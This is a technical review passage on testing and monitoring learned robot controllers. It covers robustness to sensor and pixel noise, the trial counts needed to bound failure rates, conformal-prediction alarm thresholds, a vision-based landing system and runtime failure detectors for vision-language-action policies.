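| Test condition | Original π0 | Noise-aware training |
|---|---|---|
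| No perturbation | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Random pixel noise | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 93.8% |
| Random command errors | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| Constant command offset | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| External pushes | 37.1% | 40.8% |
| Average of all 17 perturbations | 62.6% | 76.6% |

The training almost eliminated the effect of pixel errors but recovered much less of the loss from command errors. These gains were easier to achieve because the training included the same kinds of input perturbation as the test. It did not include external pushes, and the gain on those was under four points. Training on randomly chosen input perturbations did not help overall; the average was 61.8 per cent.

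Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs covering six of their seven kinds of change. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera viewpoint changed, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the starting pose changed, the one kind left out of training.

On a real robot arm, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned both versions on 25 demonstrations of one task and ran 40 perturbed trials with each. The original model succeeded in 37.5 per cent of trials and the noise-aware model in 92.5 per cent. With 100 demonstrations, the success rates rose to 65 and 95 per cent respectively, so some of the original model's weakness came from a lack of data.

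### Searching for the smallest harmful noise

The 2019 cart-pole study showed that random noise seldom produces the most harmful sequence of errors. In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) search for the smallest noise that can make a control loop fail.

The method applies to networks that choose from a short list of actions, such as "turn left" and "turn right". It builds a tree of possible futures from a given starting state, with one branch for each action. A network verification tool calculates the smallest sensor error that would make the network choose each action. The noise of a path is the largest error needed at any step along it.

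The search always extends the path that needs the least noise so far. Suppose an error of 0.2 per cent of the sensor range leads to a left turn and an error of 0.4 per cent to a right turn. The search follows the left turn first and finds that a collision there would need another error of 0.9 per cent. It then switches to the right turn, where a further error of 0.3 per cent causes a collision. The smallest noise level that allows a collision is therefore 0.4 per cent, the larger of the two errors on that path.

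No noise smaller than the level the search finds can cause a failure from the given starting state within the chosen number of steps, apart from a small numerical tolerance. If the search stops early, the noise level it has reached is still a safe lower bound. The guarantee assumes that the simulator is exact, and it covers one starting state at a time. Krish and colleagues had to sample starting states to look for the most vulnerable one, so a worse one may exist.

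For a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, the smallest harmful noise found was 0.63 per cent of the sensor range. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, tested in runs of at most 15 steps, it was 1.6 per cent. No single wrong reading was enough to cause harm in any of the experiments. Most of the aircraft collisions required errors in more than three quarters of the steps, all pushing towards the same outcome. Independent random noise would rarely produce that pattern.

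The result can also be used to check search methods that are not guaranteed to find the minimum noise that causes failure. On the cart-pole task, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning first caused a failure at 1.65 per cent noise, very close to the true minimum. Two simpler attack methods needed 13.2 and 14.7 per cent. Relying on either of these would have overestimated the worst-case tolerance at least eightfold.

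The number of paths grows quickly with the number of actions and steps, so the method cannot be used for long runs or most robot policies. Krish and colleagues also studied an aircraft rejoining a formation, replacing its continuous controls with 16 combinations of rudder and throttle. When they applied the harmful noise from this version to the original continuous controller, the aircraft came close but did not collide.

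### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

A controller can handle the noise it was trained on and still react badly to another kind of noise within the same limits. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (Turan and Jäschke, 2024) demonstrates this on a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by their boiling points. The model has 50 state variables.

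The controllers trained with normally distributed sensor errors, cut off at 3.3 standard deviations, which allowed temperature sensor errors of up to 0.775 degrees. A controller using 30 measurements and another using only four temperatures performed almost equally well with this kind of noise, with average costs of 0.0096 and 0.0094.

Turan and Jäschke then set every error to one of the two extremes. The controller with 30 measurements now varied its commands the most and regulated the temperatures worst, while the one with four temperatures performed best. They suggest that the 30-measurement controller had learned to cancel errors by combining many measurements, which worked only while the errors followed the expected distribution.

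The test changed both the typical size of the errors and the shape of their distribution. An error that is always at the limit is 3.3 times the standard deviation used in training. A specification that gave only the hard limit would not distinguish the training noise from the test noise. Turan and Jäschke call the extreme case incredibly unlikely under the original distribution, so the test shows what can happen when the noise model is wrong, but not how often it will happen.

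### How many trials are enough

If a controller fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 4.9 per cent. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives limits of 13.9 per cent for n = 20 and 5.8 per cent for n = 50.

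A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to 1.6 per cent. For any number of failures, GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer equals a small chosen value, such as 5 per cent. They accept a noise level only if this bound is below the permitted failure rate.

Testing many noise levels requires more trials at each level. At 95 per cent confidence, each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so one of 20 bounds could easily be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all 20 together, a tester can use 99.75 per cent confidence for each, which takes about 600 failure-free trials per level instead of 300.

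Measuring an ordinary success rate also takes more trials than many robot studies run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, calculates that it takes about 100 real runs to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points. Even with the 200 runs per setting in LIBERO-MOR, a success rate near 70 per cent is uncertain by about six points either way. The drop in π0.5's success rate from 74 to 70 per cent as pixel noise grew could therefore be due to chance.

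These formulas assume independent trials. GS and colleagues restart the simulator for every run and draw a new starting state and new noise. Real robots are harder to reset, and trials may share a set-up, an operator or a long period of continuous operation. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, each job starts from whatever state the previous one left, and the paper warns that counting such jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. In an extreme case, a tester might run 300 trials in ten sessions, with each session's camera alignment determining whether the whole session succeeds. The tester then has ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

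### Rare failures and untested conditions

Aviation requires far lower failure rates than such tests can establish. The permitted risk for satellite-guided landings is 2 in 10 million per approach, and supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 15 million independent approaches without a failure. Showing that a catastrophic failure occurs less than once per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

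Simulation can provide enough test hours, but it measures the failure rate only under the conditions simulated. A failure that occurs once in a billion hours may well depend on something the simulator leaves out, such as the mislabelled data on Qantas flight 72.

Even for modest requirements, the bound applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes this explicit by defining a policy's performance over a chosen distribution of environments, which vary in objects, lighting and positions. If no condition is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. This limit doesn't hold if use includes conditions that the test never produced.

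Testing each change separately does not show how well a controller tolerates combinations. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs for each pair. Two changes that separately leave 80 and 70 per cent of the original success rate would together leave 56 per cent if their effects were independent. Success under the pairs was consistently lower than this calculation predicts.

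The running example has the same problem with only one kind of sensor error. At N = 0.381, 300 runs with random noise have a 97 per cent chance of producing no failure. That result would support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. But if the sensor then develops a constant error of the same size, x exceeds 0.5 within five steps in every run.

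## Setting alarm thresholds when no noise bound exists

The alarm thresholds so far came from a noise model. No such model covers everything that can go wrong in a camera image, so engineers cannot calculate the largest residual of a healthy camera-based policy. They can instead record the policy's successful runs and set the threshold from those recordings.

### Conformal prediction

Suppose a runtime monitor computes a failure score at every step, with higher scores for more suspicious behaviour. Conformal prediction turns recorded scores into a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate:

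1. Run the policy until it has succeeded 99 times. These calibration runs must be separate from the data that trained the monitor.
2. Take the highest score in each run.
3. Sort the 99 values and set the threshold at the 95th smallest.
4. In later runs, raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

If the next run also succeeds under the same conditions as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This limit holds for any distribution of scores because it depends only on their order.

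For n calibration runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the list sorted from lowest to highest. The "+ 1" accounts for the new run and matters when n is small. With 20 runs and a target of 5 per cent, the rule picks the highest score. Without the "+ 1", it would pick the 19th smallest, which a new run exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the "+ 1", so its error rate is only approximate.

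In the running example, the worst-case residual is 2.2N. If the noise is uniform and each run lasts 100 steps, the 95th smallest of 99 recorded maxima is typically about 2.15N. This method can therefore come close to the threshold from a noise model without the engineer knowing N.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one. If the scores were random numbers, the alarm would still sound in only 5 per cent of successful runs, but also in only about 5 per cent of failed ones.

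### Thresholds that change during a task

A robot's failure score may be low while the arm moves through empty space and high whenever it grasps something. A constant threshold has to allow for the grasp, which makes the alarm insensitive during the rest of the task. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for long robot tasks, instead uses

threshold(t) = mean(t) + q × spread(t),

where mean(t) and spread(t) describe the scores of successful runs at step t. To find q, the engineer calculates how many spreads each calibration run rose above the mean at its most extreme step, then ranks these values as before.

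Suppose the score has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2 while the arm reaches for an object, and a mean of 3 and a spread of 0.5 during the grasp. With q = 2.5, the threshold is 1.5 during the reach and 4.25 during the grasp. A score of 2 during the reach then raises an alarm, but it would not with a constant threshold of 4.25.

A simpler method sets a separate 95 per cent threshold for each step, but each step of a healthy run then has a 5 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm. If 50 steps were independent, 92 per cent of healthy runs would trigger at least one. Real scores change more slowly, so the true figure is lower, but the method gives no guarantee for the whole run.

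*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared the three kinds of threshold on three simulated and two real robot tasks. The table shows the results averaged over false-alarm targets from 1 to 10 per cent.

| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures detected | Average time of detection, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
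| Constant | 13% | 59% | 45% |
| Time-varying, with guarantee | 16% | 72% | 47% |
| Separate for each step, no guarantee | 35% | 91% | 30% |

Even the two thresholds with a guarantee gave more false alarms than the targets allowed. Many test runs used objects that differed in size or position from those in the calibration runs, so the guarantee did not cover them. Each real task also had only ten calibration runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9 per cent.

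A time-varying threshold can also be wrong for the robot's current action if conditions change. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because an unfamiliar scene can slow the robot down. At step 40, for example, the robot may still be reaching for the object when the threshold for that step is set for grasping.

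### What the 5 per cent covers

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have recorded. Any one set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the true false-alarm rate for one calibration set follows a beta distribution. With 99 runs and the threshold set at the 95th smallest score, 44 per cent of calibration sets produce a rate above 5 per cent, and about one in 40 produces a rate above 10 per cent. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found the same problem in experiments: many individual failure predictors violated a bound that held on average.

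A higher threshold reduces this risk but misses more failures. If the engineer uses the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th, the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent for 96 per cent of calibration sets.

The rate is also an average over different kinds of run. If 80 per cent of runs are easy and have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the other 20 per cent can have a rate of 21 per cent and still meet the 5 per cent guarantee overall. An operator who uses the robot mostly for difficult jobs would see a false-alarm rate far above 5 per cent.

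The hardest condition to meet is that new runs resemble the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings or operator behaviour as reasons why this condition fails in real use. An alarm should help to detect these same problems.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how a stricter threshold can restore the guarantee if the engineer can bound the change between the old and new runs. For example, if no event is more than 3 percentage points more likely in the new runs than in the old ones, a threshold set for a 2 per cent false-alarm rate keeps the rate in the new runs within 5 per cent. But engineers rarely know such a bound, for much the same reasons that they have no noise bound.

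### Calibrating on failed runs

The engineer cannot tell from successful runs how many failures an alarm will miss, so limiting missed failures requires applying the same ranking to failed runs. With 19 failed runs, the engineer takes the highest score each run reached before it failed and sets the threshold at the lowest of these 19 scores. A new failed run of the same kind then has a probability of at most 1/20 of staying below the threshold.

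Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used conformal prediction for a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects. The method needs only about 1/ε unsafe examples to achieve a miss rate of ε, but each example is a failure that someone has to cause or simulate.

Calibrating on failures alone can produce many false alarms. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system for a simulated drone, built from 25 unsafe flights. The lowest miss rate that 25 flights can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8 per cent. Adding safe flights to the data reduced false alarms while keeping this guarantee.

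An engineer who wants to limit both false alarms and missed failures needs a threshold above the scores of most successful runs and below the scores of most failed ones. No such threshold exists if the two groups have similar scores.

### VLA-TuG

VLA-TuG is a small network that reads signals inside a VLA and outputs a failure score at each step. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) calibrated it to limit false alarms and late or missed detections together. They counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came by the moment the robot's mistake became apparent. Google's Gemini model labelled these moments from videos.

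The calibration, called Learn-then-Test, checks 181 candidate thresholds on recorded successes and failures. It accepts a threshold only if one that violated either target would be very unlikely to produce the recorded results. With at least 90 per cent probability, every accepted threshold meets both targets on new runs like the recorded ones. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this method limits how often an unrepresentative calibration set leads to a threshold that misses a target.

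The drawback is a wide safety margin. With 80 successful calibration runs and a false-alarm target of 15 per cent, a threshold passes only if it caused false alarms in at most three runs, which is less than 4 per cent of the runs. If no candidate passes, the method produces no threshold.

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the experiment 14 times on simulated robot-arm tasks, each time keeping some tasks out of both training and calibration. On these unseen tasks, the measured rates of both error types met the targets chosen beforehand in up to 86 per cent of repetitions, compared with at most 21 per cent for the baselines. No theorem guaranteed this result, because the tasks differed from those used for calibration.

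The 86 per cent figure covers only the false-alarm target, which was met in six of the seven repetitions where calibration found an acceptable threshold. Calibration found none in the other seven repetitions. The early-detection target was met in 57 to 90 per cent of the repetitions with a threshold, depending on the target. The 21 per cent figure is the best result for a constant conformal threshold at false-alarm targets of 15 per cent or more, while a time-varying threshold reached 29 per cent.

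The table compares Learn-then-Test with the constant conformal threshold on unseen tasks. Both used the same failure scores.

| False-alarm target | Calibration | Repetitions with a threshold | Target met | Actual false alarms | Failures detected in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 86% | 10% | 27% |
| 15% | Constant conformal | 14 of 14 | 14% | 26% | 51% |
| 30% | Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 86% | 25% | 51% |
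| 30% | Constant conformal | 14 of 14 | 0% | 57% | 77% |

Learn-then-Test with a 30 per cent target performed almost the same as the conformal threshold with a 15 per cent target. The two results come from partly different repetitions, but their similarity suggests that Learn-then-Test's advantage comes mostly from its safety margin, not from separating failures from successes better. The margin is still useful, because an operator who asks for 30 per cent and gets 25 is better off than one who asks for 15 and gets 26.

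The certified targets were also modest. With a 15 per cent false-alarm target, Learn-then-Test could certify only that the monitor detects 15 per cent of failures in time. An alarm that sounded at the start of a random 15 per cent of runs would meet both targets. The monitor's measured performance was better. With a 30 per cent false-alarm target, the certified detection rate rose to 45 per cent.

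With limits on both errors, an engineer can also calculate how often an alarm is right. If a share π of runs fail, the false-alarm rate is at most α and the detection rate is at least β, the share of alarms that come from failing runs is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

In these experiments more than half of the calibration runs failed, so with α = 30 per cent and β = 45 per cent the formula gives 67 per cent. If only 5 per cent of runs fail, the formula guarantees only 7 per cent for the same monitor, so most of its alarms could be false.

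Podolinsky and colleagues treat these proportions as trends rather than precise rates, because there were only fourteen repetitions and six of them shared their unseen tasks with others. They also tried the monitor on a real robot, but each repetition there had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs, too few for Learn-then-Test.

### Networks that estimate their own error

An engineer can train a network to output a standard deviation σ with each estimate, rather than calibrate a failure score. The alarm can then use the same statistical tests as for ordinary sensors, with a σ that changes with each image.

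Training needs only the correct answers, because the loss function rewards a realistic σ. For an estimate that is wrong by e, the usual loss is

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ.

If the error is 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 for σ = 1, 1.2 for σ = 2 and 1.5 for σ = 4, so the network's loss is lowest when σ matches the typical error for images of that kind.

Engineers then check whether the stated errors are calibrated, meaning they match how often errors of each size occur. If the errors are normally distributed, about 68 per cent of true values should lie within one σ of the estimate and 95 per cent within two. Conformal prediction can correct a poor σ. The engineer divides each error in a calibration set by its σ and applies the ranking rule to the results to get a value q. The range within qσ of the estimate then contains the true value with the chosen probability, averaged over images like those in the calibration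 set.

A calibrated network can still be uninformative. If it gave every image the same large σ, its predicted errors could match the real ones on average without showing which images are difficult. Engineers therefore also check that σ is small where the network is accurate.

Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, added such error estimates to already-trained networks without changing their predictions. This matters in aviation, where changing the predictions could mean certifying the network again. On a standard photograph dataset, a distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution fitted the errors best, as with satellite errors. They note that the estimates are specific to data like the training data.

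### A vision-based landing system

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) combines these error estimates with a consistency test from satellite navigation. The system estimates an aircraft's position and orientation from a camera image of the runway.

A network finds the four corners of the runway in the image and outputs a σ for each horizontal and vertical coordinate. A second program uses the corners' known positions on the ground to search for the aircraft position and orientation that best explain the eight coordinates, giving less weight to those with a large σ. It then calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that position and orientation.

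The program calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the calculated and detected corner coordinates. It divides each residual by its σ, adds up the squares and applies the same chi-squared test that satellite receivers use. The test assumes normal, independent errors and correct σ values. Eight coordinates and six unknowns leave two spare measurements, so a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent gives a threshold of 9.21 for the sum.

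This test can catch mistakes the network makes with high confidence. Valentin and colleagues show an image in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could make a runway of the known size look like that, so the residuals were large. A small σ makes the alarm more likely in such a case.

The system was trained on about 10,000 runway images and tested on 1,261 others. Versions built on three different standard networks had average errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels. The system processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

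Valentin and colleagues checked the error estimates for one of the three networks. The estimates were close to the real errors but slightly too small, so they suggest increasing every σ by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. Without this correction, a threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms would give about 4 per cent.

The alarm was tested by adding the 184-metre error to every test image. The faulty cases gave clearly higher sums than the healthy ones, whose sums closely followed the chi-squared distribution. The experiment covered only this large error, so it does not show how small an error the alarm can detect.

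The alarm also depends on the errors at the four corners being independent. If the network places all four corners three pixels too far to the right, a slightly different heading fits them almost perfectly, and the residuals stay small. Fog or a badly aligned camera might cause errors of this kind. Valentin and colleagues confirm that the alarm weakens as the errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated ones. The tests also used images already cropped around the runway, so they did not cover failures to find the runway in the full image.

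The 2025 system had no protection level like those of satellite receivers. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) derives one and calculates it for a simulated runway with an error of 1 pixel in each coordinate. At a distance of 1 kilometre and a permitted risk of one in 100,000, the bound on position error along the approach path was more than 400 metres. The satellite-guided LPV-200 approach has a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres, with a lower permitted risk.

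The bound is so large because the image barely changes when the aircraft is slightly farther away. Four corners also provide too little spare information to check for faults in more than one corner at a time. With 30 points along the runway edges instead of four corners, the bound fell below 26 metres. Taking the aircraft's orientation from other instruments cut the four-corner bound at 2 kilometres from over 700 metres to less than 140. The bound is proportional to the pixel error, so increasing every σ by 20 per cent would also increase the bound by 20 per cent.

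The calculation still requires the probability that the network badly misplaces a point. Satellite operators have years of monitoring data on satellite fault rates, but nobody has comparable data for neural networks that detect runway points. Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault, independent of the others.

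## Signals that reveal a failing learned controller

Conformal prediction limits a monitor's false alarms even if its failure score is useless, but the number of failures it catches depends on the score. For robot policies, researchers have built scores from unfamiliar inputs, erratic plans, activations (the outputs of individual neurons), slow progress, and predictions of what the next actions will do.

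Most studies rate these monitors by balanced accuracy or AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. AUROC is the probability that a random failed run gets a higher score than a random successful one, so it does not depend on a threshold. Both are 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for guessing.

### Unfamiliar inputs

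FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues used in their comparison of thresholds, measures unfamiliarity with two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first network's outputs on inputs from successful runs. Their outputs then match on familiar inputs and usually differ on new ones, and the size of the difference is the score. Both networks receive the policy's own encoding of the image instead of raw pixels, so the score should react mainly to changes relevant to the policy. FIPER adds up the scores over a short period because policies often tolerate a brief run of unfamiliar inputs.

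This method needs no failed runs, but an unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested the OpenVLA model in 1,400 runs of simulated tasks under seven kinds of change. It failed in 27.5 per cent of runs with a changed object layout and 77.5 per cent of runs with a changed camera view. Overall, 751 runs succeeded, so raising an alarm for every unfamiliar scene would have been wrong more than half the time.

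### Scattered and inconsistent plans

FIPER therefore also checks the policy's plans. At each step, the policy generates a batch of action chunks from the same image. FIPER sorts the planned values into bins and calculates their entropy, which is low if the plans fall into a few tight groups. For example, 100 plans split evenly between two bins have an entropy of 1 bit, while 100 spread evenly over ten bins have 3.3 bits. FIPER uses entropy because a wide spread between plans is not necessarily bad, since a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side.

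The alarm sounds only if the input is unfamiliar and the plans are scattered. Requiring both is meant to avoid false alarms in new scenes that the policy can handle.

Sentinel, a monitor first published in 2024, compares a robot's plans over time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes its two parts, a consistency check and a progress check, neither of which needs failed runs. The robot executes only the beginning of each plan before planning again, so consecutive plans overlap. The consistency check samples many plans at each step and measures how much their distribution has changed over the overlapping part. The test tasks included closing a box in simulation and tucking in a chair with a real robot.

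Römer and colleagues point out that this check can flag a decision as a failure. If half of the sampled plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and a moment later all of them pass on the left, the distribution has changed sharply although nothing is wrong.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) uses a check that needs less computation, comparing a single plan with the previous one. Suppose the old plan put the robot's hand at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres over the next three steps, and the new plan puts it at 10, 11 and 12. The average difference is 1 centimetre and the new plan covers 2 centimetres, so the score is 0.5. Dividing by the distance covered makes the same disagreement count more during slow, precise movements. A running average then gives each new value a weight of one tenth, which suppresses brief changes of plan but means that a lasting jump in disagreement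 takes seven planning steps to move the score halfway to its new level.

### Activations inside the network

VLA-FAIL also compares the activations just before the policy's output with those recorded on its training data. It combines their differences from the training average into one score, as the innovation test does for several sensors. It raises an alarm if either this activation score or the consistency score exceeds its threshold.

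Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each. They mainly scored monitors by the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose, so the scores do not give a false-alarm rate for any one threshold. The consistency score alone averaged 0.95 for the model X-VLA and 0.83 for π0.5. Adding the activation score lowered these averages to 0.94 and 0.77, though it helped on some of the tasks where consistency did poorly. The combined monitor adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

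A monitor can instead learn from examples of success and failure, but people usually label only the outcome of the whole run. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and fails only when putting it down, SAFE, an earlier monitor, still trains on every step of that run as an example of failure.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training on the highest score in each run, which must be higher in a failed run than in a successful one by a set margin. Training also aims to raise the average score after the steepest rise in a failed run above the average before it. Nobody has to mark when the failure began. With otherwise identical settings, labelling every step with the run's outcome reduced balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

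On the simulated LIBERO-10 tasks, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was 0.85 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0, and these scores barely changed on tasks left out of training. On VLABench, another benchmark, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.71 on tasks left out of training. On a real robot arm, it was between 0.91 and 0.97. Park and colleagues set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 15 to 25 per cent, which is high for a robot that works all day.

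### Progress towards the goal

A stuck robot can have a familiar camera view and consistently plan to stay where it is. To catch such failures, Sentinel's progress check shows camera images to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is progressing. The model needs no task-specific training, but it is slow and can recognise a mistake only once it is visible.

Park and colleagues tried a similar check with an 8-billion-parameter model. The check had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 and took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with 0.84 and a millisecond for Hide-and-Seek. However, it raised an alarm if the model gave even one negative answer during a run, and such a strict rule produces many false alarms.

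In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) estimate progress from the policy's activations. They label each step of a successful run with the share of the run remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and fit a weighted sum of activations to these labels. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, the remaining share at step 60 should be 0.4. A reading of 0.7 at that step means the robot is 0.3 behind schedule, and the alarm sounds if this lag exceeds a threshold.

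The test of the Progress Probes monitor used 300 successful and 300 failed runs of π0.5 in simulation. With false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, the monitor caught 64 per cent of failures by the end of the run but only 19 per cent by the halfway point. A version of SAFE trained on an additional 300 failed runs caught 72 per cent by the end and 37 per cent by halfway. Progress Probes does not require collecting failed runs, but it can react only after the robot has fallen behind.

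Bhardwaj and colleagues also compared it with Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from robot videos. Robometer detected 33 per cent of failures by the end without further training, and 72 per cent after training on successes and failures from these tasks.

The real-robot results are less clear. Across 120 runs of six tasks, the paper reports that the progress monitor distinguished failed moments from successful ones with an average AUROC of 0.78. However, the monitor's six per-task figures average only 0.72, compared with 0.76 for a detector of unfamiliar activations. The paper's average may pool moments from all tasks. On pouring coffee beans, the monitor scored 0.26, far worse than guessing, but 0.84 when trained only on other tasks. With 20 runs per task, these figures can't be very precise.

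### Predicting the result of the next action

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk before the robot moves. One network learns from successful and failed runs to score the risk in camera images. Its target score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one. A second network takes the current image's encoding and the proposed actions, and predicts the encoding of the image the robot will see afterwards. The first network's scoring layer then rates this predicted encoding. An alarm sounds if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

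To check that the prediction depends on the actions, Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy for OpenVLA dropped from 0.76 to 0.67. The published averages imply that adding the prediction to the present image raised the share of failures caught from 70 to 81 per cent, but also raised false alarms from 21 to 27 per cent.

### Comparisons on the same runs

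Liu and colleagues also ran several older monitors on the same recorded runs. The table gives the failures caught, the successful runs with a false alarm, and the average time at which a correct alarm came, as a share of the run. These figures are calculated from the paper's averages of balanced accuracy, time-weighted accuracy and detection time, over false-alarm targets from 5 to 25 per cent.

| Monitor | Needs failed runs | π0 on LIBERO-10: caught / false alarms / time | π0.5 on RoboTwin: caught / false alarms / time |
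|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, consistency check only | No | 94 / 79 / 19% | 75 / 64 / 13% |
| FIPER | No | 85 / 12 / 43% | 85 / 22 / 40% |
| SAFE | Yes | 84 / 11 / 26% | 55 / 22 / 29% |
| ReAP | Yes | 78 / 5 / 22% | 86 / 29 / 19% |

Sentinel's consistency check catches failures early mainly because it raises an alarm in most runs. FIPER does well without any failed runs, but its alarms come late. ReAP gives the fewest false alarms for π0, but more than any method except Sentinel for π0.5. Each of ReAP's two alarms has its own false-alarm allowance, so an average target of 15 per cent permits up to 30 per cent in total. FIPER raises an alarm only when both its scores are high, which reduces false alarms.

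On three real tasks, again with shared recordings, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for folding cloth, compared with 0.69 for SAFE. The scores were 0.90 and 0.89 for stacking plates, and 0.80 and 0.68 for picking up cubes.

In the shared simulation test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, FIPER's entropy score and the progress monitor carried over to new tasks better than FIPER's unfamiliarity score. On tasks left out of training, the unfamiliarity score's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.66, probably because everything about a new task is unfamiliar. The entropy score's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, and the progress monitor's stayed at about 0.90.

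Results from different papers are much harder to compare. Liu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.69 for SAFE on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10, while Park and colleagues report 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The monitor, policy and benchmark are nominally the same, but the recorded runs, training data and thresholds differ. Hide-and-Seek's 0.85 and ReAP's 0.77 for the same policy therefore do not show which monitor is better. The papers on VLA-FAIL, Hide-and-Seek, Progress Probes and ReAP do not test these four monitors against one another, and each team ran the competing methods itself.

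### Alarm time and the start of a failure

An alarm halfway through a run may be early or late, depending on when the robot went wrong. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, therefore reviewed 500 LIBERO-10 runs for each of three policies and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. They also marked recoveries, so a successful run could contain a period of failure.

The FailureSpot monitor first trains on rough labels calculated from the inconsistency of plans and the size of planned movements. People then mark the failures in the 15 per cent of runs from the three training tasks about which the monitor is least certain. On the seven other tasks, the simpler of its two versions distinguished failed moments from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91 for π0, 0.86 for π0-FAST and 0.63 for OpenVLA. Its AUROC for whole OpenVLA runs was 0.50, no better than guessing.

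At the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average start of failure. This is encouraging, but Ma and colleagues identified the threshold from the test results, and very early alarms can offset late ones in the average. An alarm that precedes any visible mistake may also be a false alarm in a run that happened to fail later.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that a monitor using all activations at one point in the network raised 29 to 38 per cent of its alarms before the simulator registered the start of a failure. A monitor using selected, named features raised only 7 to 21 per cent of its alarms before that point, but its alarms came later.

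### Shifted conditions and new kinds of failure

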